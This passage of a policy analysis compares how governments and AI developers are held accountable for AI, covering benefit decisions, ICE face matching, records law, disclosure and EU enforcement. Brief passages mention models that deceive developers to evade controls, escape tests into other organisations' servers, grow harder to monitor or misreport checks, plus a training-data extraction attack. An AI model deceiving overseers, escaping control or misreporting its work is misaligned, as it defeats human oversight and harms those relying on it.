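However, officials do not always defer to software. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, they were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from software or a person. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which tested civil servants soon after the childcare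 benefits scandal. The scandal may have made them more careful, but it is not known how long that effect would last.

Reviewers can also catch mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong. They also had information from the call and the county's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit the family. An official who sees only the software's summary lacks that information.

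A broader analysis, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), supports the same conclusion. It combined results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did best on tasks where people outperformed the AI. Adding an official is therefore most useful when that official has information the software lacks, such as why a claimant's income stopped in March.

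The fraud tool in the earlier example flagged 3,870 claims a year. Giving each claim that kind of review, at two hours each, would take 7,740 hours, the work of four or five full-time officials. At ten minutes each, one official could finish in about four months, but would mostly agree with the software.

Staff cuts make the shorter review more likely. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because his agency no longer had the resources (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He was talking about AI agents and network security, not decisions on people's claims, and he wanted those agents to have minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection disagreed and favoured human involvement. A department that cannot afford people to watch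 its networks may also struggle to pay for two-hour reviews of farm-aid applications, for which OMB's memo requires human oversight whatever the budget.

### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that the Department of Homeland Security uses in immigration enforcement. An officer photographs someone's face, and the app searches government databases for a match. FedScoop describes it as one of the department's most controversial high-impact uses. In January 2026, *Wired* reported that, according to the department's inventory, the app was already in use although Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had not finished the required impact assessment. When FedScoop checked in April, the department had not posted an updated inventory showing whether it had met the deadline.

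Unlike a veteran whose claim is read by software, a person scanned by ICE on the street knows about the scan but cannot refuse it. According to an internal document reported by the technology news site 404 Media in October 2025, ICE gives people no chance to decline, and the Department of Homeland Security keeps the photographs, even those of citizens, for 15 years. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that they treat a match as "definitive". He said an officer may then ignore evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate.

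No face matcher is accurate enough to justify that. Suppose an app compares a face with 200 million photographs and confuses two strangers once in 100 million comparisons. Someone who isn't in the database would still match two wrong photographs on average. Poor light or a moving subject makes errors more likely. Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025) criticised ICE for taking a tool meant for the border onto the streets, and Vought's memo itself lists inappropriate repurposing among the causes of AI risk.

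Human review and appeal work badly here. The reviewer is the officer who took the photograph and has minutes to decide, and a successful appeal weeks later cannot undo the detention. But a correct match might let a citizen without papers go home sooner, and officers who rely on their own impressions also make mistakes. The most useful safeguard would be a rule that a match can prompt an officer to check someone's documents but never to disregard them.

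The problem may also spread beyond federal agencies. Cox (2026) reports in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE plans to give potentially more than a thousand agencies a face-recognition app that verifies immigration status. OMB's memo covers AI used on behalf of a federal agency, so ICE might remain responsible for the app. But the memo does not bind local police departments, and someone scanned at a traffic stop could struggle to find out which government should hear their complaint.

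### Personal data inside models and chat logs

Developers affect privacy before any agency uses their models. Training adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts the next piece of text, and the model can then reproduce, word for word, a passage that appears many times in the data.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. The model eventually stopped repeating it and sometimes produced passages from its training data. For about $200, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, and about 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal information, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They warned OpenAI before publishing. Developers can reduce the problem by removing duplicates and personal details before training, but outsiders can't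 reliably check how well they have done this. After training, a company can't delete one person's data from the weights as it could from a database, so it usually blocks the output instead.

A company's policy of deleting conversations is a weak promise, because a court can suspend it and the company can change it. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others. OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended that September. Anthropic changed its consumer terms the same year. It now keeps chats for up to five years, instead of 30 days, if the user agrees to their use in training.

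European data-protection law applies to training AI models. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To treat it as anonymous, the developer has to show that attempts to extract personal data from it are very unlikely to succeed. The Board also accepted that a developer may rely on its "legitimate interests" instead of consent, if the training needs the data and people's rights do not outweigh those interests. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adult users' public posts, though only in urgent proceedings.

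EU governments now want to make it easier to train AI on personal data. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the governments would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data but streamline the use of that data for AI training. The privacy group noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the result "massive loopholes for AI". The governments still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the GDPR remains unchanged for now.

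Developers also include privacy in their rules for how models should behave. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec requires the company's models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people, even when it is available online. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values the model should weigh. Such rules can stop a chatbot from giving a stalker someone's address, but the person who lives there cannot enforce them, and they do not remove the address from the training data.

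### Why claimants can't appeal to the developer

Someone who loses a benefit because of a model's mistake usually cannot appeal to the company that trained the model. The claimant has no contract with the developer, and the developer lacks the case file and the power to restore the payment. The AI Act reflects this by making the deployer responsible for explanations.

Developers set some conditions on use. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 bars customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including essential government services and migration. OpenAI could cut off an agency that broke this rule, but a person affected by the decision cannot force it to.

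This arrangement is reasonable for a single case, but less so when the same flaw affects many cases. Suppose fifty agencies use a model that regularly misreads handwritten doctors' notes. Each successful appeal corrects one decision, but the tribunal has no reason to notify the developer, so the model keeps making the same mistake elsewhere. Agencies could fix this with little effort by sending the vendor an anonymised description of every model error that an appeal exposes.

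### Who covers the privacy of training data

Vought defines the risks of using AI as those that affect the outcome of a decision or action. The definition explicitly excludes risks to the privacy, security and confidentiality of a model's training or input data. An agency could therefore manage every risk in the definition while its supplier trained a model on veterans' medical records.

Other provisions partly cover the government's own data. The same memo advises agencies to assess whether a model might reveal sensitive details of the data used to build it, and to seek contract terms that stop vendors from training commercial products on agency data without express permission. Both provisions use "should", while the high-impact practices use "must". The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how agencies disclose personal records, and the E-Government Act of 2002 requires a privacy impact assessment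 for many systems that collect them.

None of this applies to data a developer gathered from the internet before the agency became a customer. In the EU, the GDPR still governs that data and national authorities enforce it, because the AI Act leaves data-protection law in place. The United States has no general federal privacy law, and state laws such as California's largely exempt publicly available information. The main American rules for developers do not cover this data either, since they deal with catastrophic harm. An American who finds that a chatbot can produce their old home address may have no better remedy than the company's removal form.

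## What must be published or reported

A veteran who does not know that a department uses AI to read claims has no reason to ask about it. Public-sector rules deal with this mainly by requiring agencies to publish lists of their AI systems. Developers publish much longer documents about far fewer products, and they send some information only to regulators.

### The American inventories

A use-case inventory is an agency's public list of the AI systems it uses and what it uses them for. Agencies use OMB's form to report each system's purpose, expected benefits, outputs and stage of development, and whether they bought or built it. For high-impact uses, they must also answer questions about testing, the impact assessment and appeals.

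Inventory entries can be brief. For example, one in the National Archives' *Inventory of NARA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Cases* describes a pilot tool that helps staff search an internal guide when they handle veterans' requests for records. The entry lists better speed and accuracy as benefits but includes no figures for either.

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the latest total as 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757 in 2024. The government later expanded the 2024 list to 2,133 uses, which would make the increase about 69%. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 3,611. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the growth probably came from both better reporting and new uses, and also from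 NASA, whose list had grown sharply.

The total is a poor measure of how much AI the government uses, because an assistant with 50,000 users may count as one entry or none. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) describes listing every use of off-the-shelf commercial products as impracticable and let agencies certify that such uses existed instead. Agencies still had to list every high-impact use. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies did not have to certify anything. A chatbot that summarises meeting minutes might therefore appear only in a certification. If an employee started using it on asylum interviews, the public list would omit that use until the agency noticed it.

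Some agencies have published incomplete inventories of their AI uses, or none. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 through 2024. Its first, in March 2026, listed seven uses. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found a more serious gap at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which uses AI to help choose whom to audit. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) concluded that the IRS inventory left out some uses and did not always identify benefits.

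These problems date back to at least the fiscal year 2022 inventories, in which GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data for 15 of 20 agencies. Two of these inventories included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which nearly half of federal agencies had failed to publish a required inventory.

Other gaps are deliberate. The Justice Department acknowledges that its list is incomplete because it withholds some information under laws and policies on information sharing, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. The FBI still listed 50 uses, nine of them high-impact and some involving facial recognition. Withholding details of an investigation can be justified, but readers of a partial list cannot tell whether a bureau doesn't use a technology or left it out.

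Agencies also disclose little about their exceptions. Langevin examined four agencies' plans for complying with M-25-21. Two of the agencies said they expected to grant no waivers, and the other two, Homeland Security and the General Services Administration, did not disclose whether they had any. The Labor Department has its own impact assessment form, but the completed assessments do not appear to be public.

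Inventories have been most useful to reporters, who used them to find that Mobile Fortify was running without a finished impact assessment. They help claimants less because they list systems rather than individual decisions. A veteran can learn that the Department of Veterans Affairs has a tool for reading medical evidence, but not whether anyone used it on a particular claim.

### The British and Dutch registers

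The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires more detail. Each record has a short explanation for the general public and a longer section on who is responsible for the tool, how it affects decisions, what data it uses and what could go wrong. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024, though no statute requires its use. The register held only 33 records by January 2025, as the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee pointed out that March, but it has grown since.

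The Dutch government opened its algorithm register in December 2022, after the childcare benefits scandal, with about a hundred entries. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about their AI and counted 433 systems. Only 5% of these, or about 20, were in the register. Some were still experiments, but the audit shows that a largely voluntary register can leave out most of the AI a government uses.

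The British and Dutch registers can both include simple rule-based software as well as AI. A British or Dutch version of Robodebt could therefore be listed, while an American one would fall outside OMB's definition of AI. Once the postponed high-risk rules apply, public authorities in the EU will also have to register most of their high-risk systems in a European database.

### When a prompt becomes a federal record

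A veteran who appeals a decision can ask for the case file, but the file will show what the AI contributed only if someone kept a record of it. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their decisions adequately, and freedom-of-information requests and congressional inquiries depend on those documents.

Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 2026), using AI does not in itself create a federal record. Whether AI material becomes a record depends on what the agency does with it, such as relying on it in a decision, sharing it or adding it to an agency system.

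| Probably a federal record | Probably not a federal record |
|---|---|
| A prompt that staff save in an agency system and then share or use officially | A query result that nobody acts on |
| A meeting summary that staff circulate or treat as the official one | Meeting notes that one person keeps as a reminder |
| A log of an employee's AI use that the agency captures for an investigation | The same log, if it stays in the AI system and nobody uses it |
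| Code written by or for the agency | A commercial product such as ChatGPT, unless the agency significantly modifies it |
| Copies of agency records used to train AI | Training data that the agency must return to a vendor |

It is hard to tell whether an AI output is a record when it influences a decision but nobody saves it. Suppose an official asks a chatbot whether the medical evidence supports a claim, reads the answer on screen, and writes the denial in their own words. The official relied on the answer, which suggests that it is a record. But the National Archives lists outputs as likely records if staff have saved them in an agency system, and adds that an agency has not necessarily "received" material that remains only on a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude. Each agency decides such cases for itself.

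Agencies may destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create another record, as soon as the later record exists. If an agency classified an AI summary as intermediary, it could delete the summary once the denial letter was finished, before the veteran had a chance to appeal. The agency could instead decide that it has a legal need to keep the summary, and it should do so when a benefit is contested.

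Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argue in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies that fail to record their AI interactions shield their decisions from oversight. The argument is strongest when the decision affects a particular person. For example, if a chatbot misread a blood test, an appeal tribunal that saw only the official's own words would have no reason to suspect the error.

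Keeping everything would also have drawbacks. AI had more than 3.4 million users across the government in May, according to *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026). If each user wrote five prompts per working day, agencies would accumulate 17 million prompts a day, many with personal details that someone could steal. Officials have also never had to keep every rough note.

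A narrower rule would avoid most of this. In an example from the National Archives, an agency requires its freedom-of-information staff to keep in each case file any prompts they used to search for records. A benefits agency could likewise keep every prompt and answer about a claim in that claim's file. Software can do this automatically, and the claimant could then see what the official had asked.

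The same question has come up at the White House, where a separate law covers presidential records. Dille (2026), in *Trump's AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records*, reports that two leading House Democrats are seeking records of the president's AI use.

### Safety frameworks, system cards and confidential reports

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, as well as a report on each new frontier model they release. A system card can serve as that report if it summarizes the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators.

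| Document | Who receives it | When | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (SB 53) | The public | Published in advance, reviewed every year | All of it, except redactions |
| System card or similar report (SB 53) | The public | At or before release | All of it, except redactions |
| Summary of risks from internal use (SB 53) | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Nothing |
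| Model report (EU Code) | AI Office | By the time the model goes on sale | A summary, if needed to manage the risks |

SB 53 lets developers redact text to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe the kind of information removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is better than letting companies omit information without saying so, because an investigator can later check whether the stated reason was genuine.

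The EU's model report gives the regulator, the AI Office, much more information than the public gets, and the Office can question the company about it. Outside researchers can't, and they might notice a mistake that the Office misses.

Developers have sometimes published system cards late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first model card for it weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. SB 53 now requires developers to publish such a report by the time they release a model, but only if the model meets the law's definition of a frontier model.

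Company disclosures can also be sparse. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by a team including researchers at Stanford, scored companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average fell to 40 from 58 the year before, though some of the fall may reflect new indicators and newly added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and the effects of their models in use. A benefits agency would particularly want to know about the data and the effects.

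Developers nonetheless publish some information that agencies seldom disclose. OpenAI's system cards, for example, describe how its models failed in tests. Few entries in agencies' AI inventories mention that a tool makes mistakes, let alone how many.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Developers must report some incidents within days.

| Rule | Incident | Time limit for the first report |
|---|---|---|
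| EU Code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
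| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours |

The time limits start when the company learns of the incident or, in New York, when it determines that one has occurred. A company that investigates slowly can therefore delay its report. Both states can fine a developer that fails to report.

Whether a developer must report an incident depends on how the rules define one. In California's SB 53, a critical safety incident generally involves death or injury, or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The law also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was reported hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so SB 53 might not cover the break-in unless the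 models also deceived OpenAI in that way. The break-in would fit more easily into the EU Code's category for cybersecurity breaches.

Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but they cannot use the state's public records law to read companies' reports. The office is due to publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027. These summaries could show how common incidents are without identifying weaknesses that attackers could use.

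M-25-21 sets no comparable deadline for agencies. If a benefits agency discovered that its fraud tool had wrongly flagged 3,000 people, it would have to deal with the problem, but the memo would not require it to notify the public or the people affected. Other laws might, for example if the tool had leaked personal data. The agency would know whom the tool had flagged, so it would have little excuse for not telling them.

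### Protection for whistleblowers

Regulators also rely on employees, because a company may hide an incident instead of reporting it by the deadline. SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone senior in the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee monthly updates on the investigation.

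The protection is so narrow that a salesperson who learned that a company had hidden a dangerous test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, as would someone on the safety team who wanted to report a discriminatory hiring tool. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office has an anonymous reporting tool.

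Contracts can discourage even protected employees from speaking out. Until 2024, departing OpenAI staff could lose their vested shares under their exit agreements if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the clause after journalists reported it, and said it had never taken anyone's shares.

Federal employees have broader legal protection, which covers reports of any violation of law, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority, or a specific danger to public health or safety. An analyst in a benefits agency could report an unlawful fraud-detection tool to an inspector general without showing that it might cause a catastrophe. Separate, weaker rules apply in the intelligence agencies, whose AI is also missing from the public inventories.

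### The unpublished White House framework

The White House has not published the voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models that it discussed with companies in August 2026. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the June order behind the framework classifies the process for testing models' hacking abilities but does not require the government to publish the framework itself. Axios found it unclear which "trusted partners" would get early access to models and whether these could include foreign governments.

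*White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (Campus Technology, 2026), citing Politico, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft and sent joint feedback. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source companies were mostly left out.

The June order states that the review is not a mandatory licence. But Forlini reports that in the same month the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market through export controls, then worked with the company on security before making them available. After that, developers may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review.

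On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued four government bodies under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the request for information on the framework, its legal authority and the participating companies. The group argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products, with no oversight from Congress.

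The White House has a reasonable case for some secrecy. Campus Technology points out that detailed hacking benchmarks could help malicious actors evaluate or improve their own systems. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety* quotes a White House spokesperson who went further, arguing that even unclassified material need not be "broadcast" to everyone.

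Critics reply that nobody can check whether the government applies secret rules consistently. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations, including the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, asked President Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that parts of it might have to stay confidential, but wanted its standards, requirements and structure to be public. They also warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models.

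The critics are right about most of the framework. An attacker could learn a lot from the test questions but very little from a deadline, a list of participants or an explanation of who makes the final decision. The Dutch court ruled against SyRI despite a similar argument for secrecy. If a threshold has to stay secret, people outside the White House with security clearances, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee, could check that officials apply it equally to every company.

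A Semafor columnist suggested a less sinister explanation, that the government may not have much of a framework to hide yet. If so, publishing it would pose little security risk and would let outside experts help improve it.

### Could an agency fill in its register from a system card?

Suppose the benefits agency wants to write a public record of its fraud tool that is as detailed as a British one. The agency has the contractor's manual and the developer's latest system card.

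| Entry in the record | What the developer's documents can supply |
|---|---|
| Model and version | The name, once the contractor reveals which model it uses |
| Purpose and legal basis | Nothing |
| Training data | A general description |
| Accuracy on benefit claims | Nothing |
| Known weaknesses | Test results on false statements, hidden instructions and similar problems |
| Personal data in use | The developer's terms for storing prompts, but not what staff enter |
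| Human review and appeals | Nothing |

The agency could therefore complete only a few entries this way, and it would need to take care even with those. A model that resists 98% of hidden instructions in the developer's tests may do worse on scanned letters from claimants. If the developer updates the model, the card the agency copied from may no longer describe the product it uses.

The documentation promised under the EU Code would help the agency a little, but it goes to the contractor, and the agency would have to persuade the contractor to share it. The agency might find more answers in the confidential model report, but that report goes to the AI Office.

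Developers' warnings can also fail to reach agencies, because an inventory entry may name the contractor but not the model inside its product. If a developer discovered that one version of its model reports checks it never made, nobody could use such entries to find the agencies that rely on that version. Adding the model's name and version to every inventory would take each agency a few minutes per system, and the developer could then warn the offices deciding people's claims.

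## Who can enforce the rules

A benefits agency that never writes its impact assessment violates an instruction from OMB, which is part of the same government. When a developer breaks its own safety framework, a regulator may be able to fine it, or there may be no one to enforce the framework, depending on where the developer sells the model.

### How a government polices its own agencies

The one strict rule in Vought's memo is that an agency must "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that does not follow the minimum practices. But each agency judges its own compliance, and the memo sets no penalty for continuing a noncompliant use. The chief AI officer who oversees compliance must also promote AI adoption. Langevin adds that some of these officers serve only in an acting capacity or combine the post with unrelated work.

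An agency's chief AI officer must base a waiver on a written risk assessment of the particular system, cannot delegate the decision, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. Agencies must also disclose their waivers to the public, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out. OMB receives the evidence for each waiver, but the memo does not require OMB to approve the waiver.

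OMB's strongest power over agencies is budgetary, because it reviews their budget requests and controls how quickly they can spend what Congress gives them. Vought's memo does not tie either power to compliance. OMB also has mixed motives, since it tells agencies in the same memo to be "forward-leaning" about AI. It would be unlikely to start by cutting the budget for an anti-fraud tool that saves $50 million a year.

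Other bodies can investigate an agency too, though few of them can stop a system.

| Body | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OMB | Demand documentation, change the rules, put pressure on budgets | Answers to the president |
| Inspectors general | Obtain records, question staff, report to Congress | Cannot order an agency to stop |
| Audit offices, such as GAO | Audit agencies and publish recommendations | Cannot make an agency adopt them |
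| European data-protection authorities | Order a public body to stop using personal data and, in some countries, fine it | Cover only personal data |
| Courts | Block a system, overturn a decision, sometimes award compensation | Cannot act until someone sues |

Inspectors general work inside agencies but report to Congress as well as to the agency head. In January 2026, the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general warned that the department's health service had no formal way to track risks from the AI chat tools its clinicians were using. Agencies seldom disclose such problems themselves. But a president can remove inspectors general, and President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

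European data-protection authorities are more independent, and some can fine a government department. The Dutch authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021 for how it handled the nationality data of childcare benefit applicants, and another €3.7 million in 2022 for keeping an unlawful fraud blacklist. The first fine comes to about €63 for each parent the government now recognises as a victim. The money also came from taxpayers, so the amount is unlikely to have deterred anyone. An order to stop using the data would have helped parents more if it had come early enough.

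### What a veteran can enforce

M-25-21 gives the veteran no right that a court can enforce, so only OMB can hold an agency accountable for failing to offer a human review or an appeal.

The veteran can still appeal the denial itself to the Board of Veterans' Appeals and then to a specialised federal court. Those bodies decide whether the department treated the claim correctly under veterans' law, so they would have little reason to ask whether anyone had tested the software. The veteran could also complain to the inspector general or a member of Congress, who might investigate but could not restore the payment.

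Lawsuits over automated decisions in the United States have therefore relied on older law. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS that wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. The state reviewed 22,427 accusations that the software had made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court let claimants seek damages for violations of the state constitution's guarantee of due process, and the state settled for $20 million. A veteran suing a federal agency would have more difficulty, because people generally cannot win damages from a federal agency for breaching the federal constitution.

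British law requires a data-protection impact assessment, so a court can examine one. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force's assessment was deficient and that the police had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. An American in the same position could not use OMB's memo to challenge an assessment.

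### What agencies had done by the April 2026 deadline

After the 3 April 2026 deadline for the high-impact practices, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and reported the status of 15.

| Position in April 2026 | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Reported that they complied | Labor, Veterans Affairs, NASA |
| Had met only some requirements | State, Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |
| Reclassified systems as not high-impact | Energy, EPA |
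| Identified no high-impact uses | National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration |
| Published an inventory without risk levels | General Services Administration |
| Neither replied nor published an update | Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation |

Veterans Affairs, which had the most to do, filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It retired four other uses or moved them back to a stage before deployment, where the requirements do not apply. Those four are some of the best evidence that the duty to stop has an effect. Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short, but did not say how many.

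The claims of compliance need checking, however. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, yet it reported in its own inventory that monitoring was still in development and the independent review was incomplete. The 810 answers from Veterans Affairs could contain similar gaps, and readers of the inventory cannot tell whether a test took place or how well it went.

An agency has little reason to request a waiver when reclassifying the system takes less work. The Energy Department listed two of Microsoft's Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as high-impact and later reversed the decision, and EPA did the same with a records management system. Both reversals may be right, since an office assistant or a filing tool is seldom a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights, but they came just as the label would have started to create work for the agencies.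 The only waiver that FedScoop described excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos from independent review, and the Energy Department did not need that waiver because it had not classed the tool as high-impact.

The five agencies that published nothing are a greater worry. They include Homeland Security, which runs Mobile Fortify; the Justice Department, which includes the FBI; and Health and Human Services, which oversees Medicare. Homeland Security had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, which explains some delay, but it had known about the deadline for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries told FedScoop that agencies had in effect had since March 2024 to prepare, because the earlier memo imposed similar practices.

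OMB could have ordered any of these agencies to stop using a system that did not comply, but it did not publicly report any such order.

### The AI Office's powers over developers

The AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, the Office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), require corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so the maximum is 3% for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

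The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the news site Euractiv that the Office wanted to know how developers prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules.

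If a company does not answer, the Commission can issue a second request and then a fine. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control, and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The first serious test of enforcement concerns the models that broke into other organisations' systems during the summer. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked how many incidents occurred,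 where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed. The Commission is also asking about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The companies may have a defence. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents. But it does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a test is no longer confined to the laboratory once the model is inside someone else's servers. The defence would also be weaker for any model already on sale. If the lawyers are right, the EU's rules on loss of control would not apply at the stage when developers know least about what a model will do.

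Staffing also limits enforcement. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the Office's staff work on AI safety. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can help, and the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* mentions a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, but panel members have other jobs. Uuk summarises an open letter in which civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations and to use all of its powers, including fines and removal from the market.

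The AI Office has also opened a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. The contractor behind the benefits agency's fraud tool could use it to report a developer that withheld the documentation the Act requires, but the claimant would have to go elsewhere. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that the Office supervises AI systems only if the same company also made the underlying model or if they form part of a very large platform or search engine. National authorities supervise most others, including those of most public bodies, and many of these authorities were slow to start. Yicai, citing the European Parliament's research service, reports that only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their single point of contact by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

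### How large the penalties are

| Rule | Who can face a fine | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, national public bodies | Depends on the member state | Depends on the member state |
| EU AI Act, EU institutions | The institutions themselves | €1.5 million for banned practices, €750,000 for other breaches |
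| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | AI companies | 30 million won, about $20,000 |
| OMB memo M-25-21 | Nobody | None |

For a developer with annual revenue of $40 billion, the largest EU fine would be $1.2 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 would equal about 13 minutes of its revenue. A developer that broke the law many times would pay more, and bad publicity or an investigation might cost more than the fine. But the fine alone gives a large company little reason to delay a profitable model by even a day. New York's legislature originally passed fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, and the governor negotiated them down.

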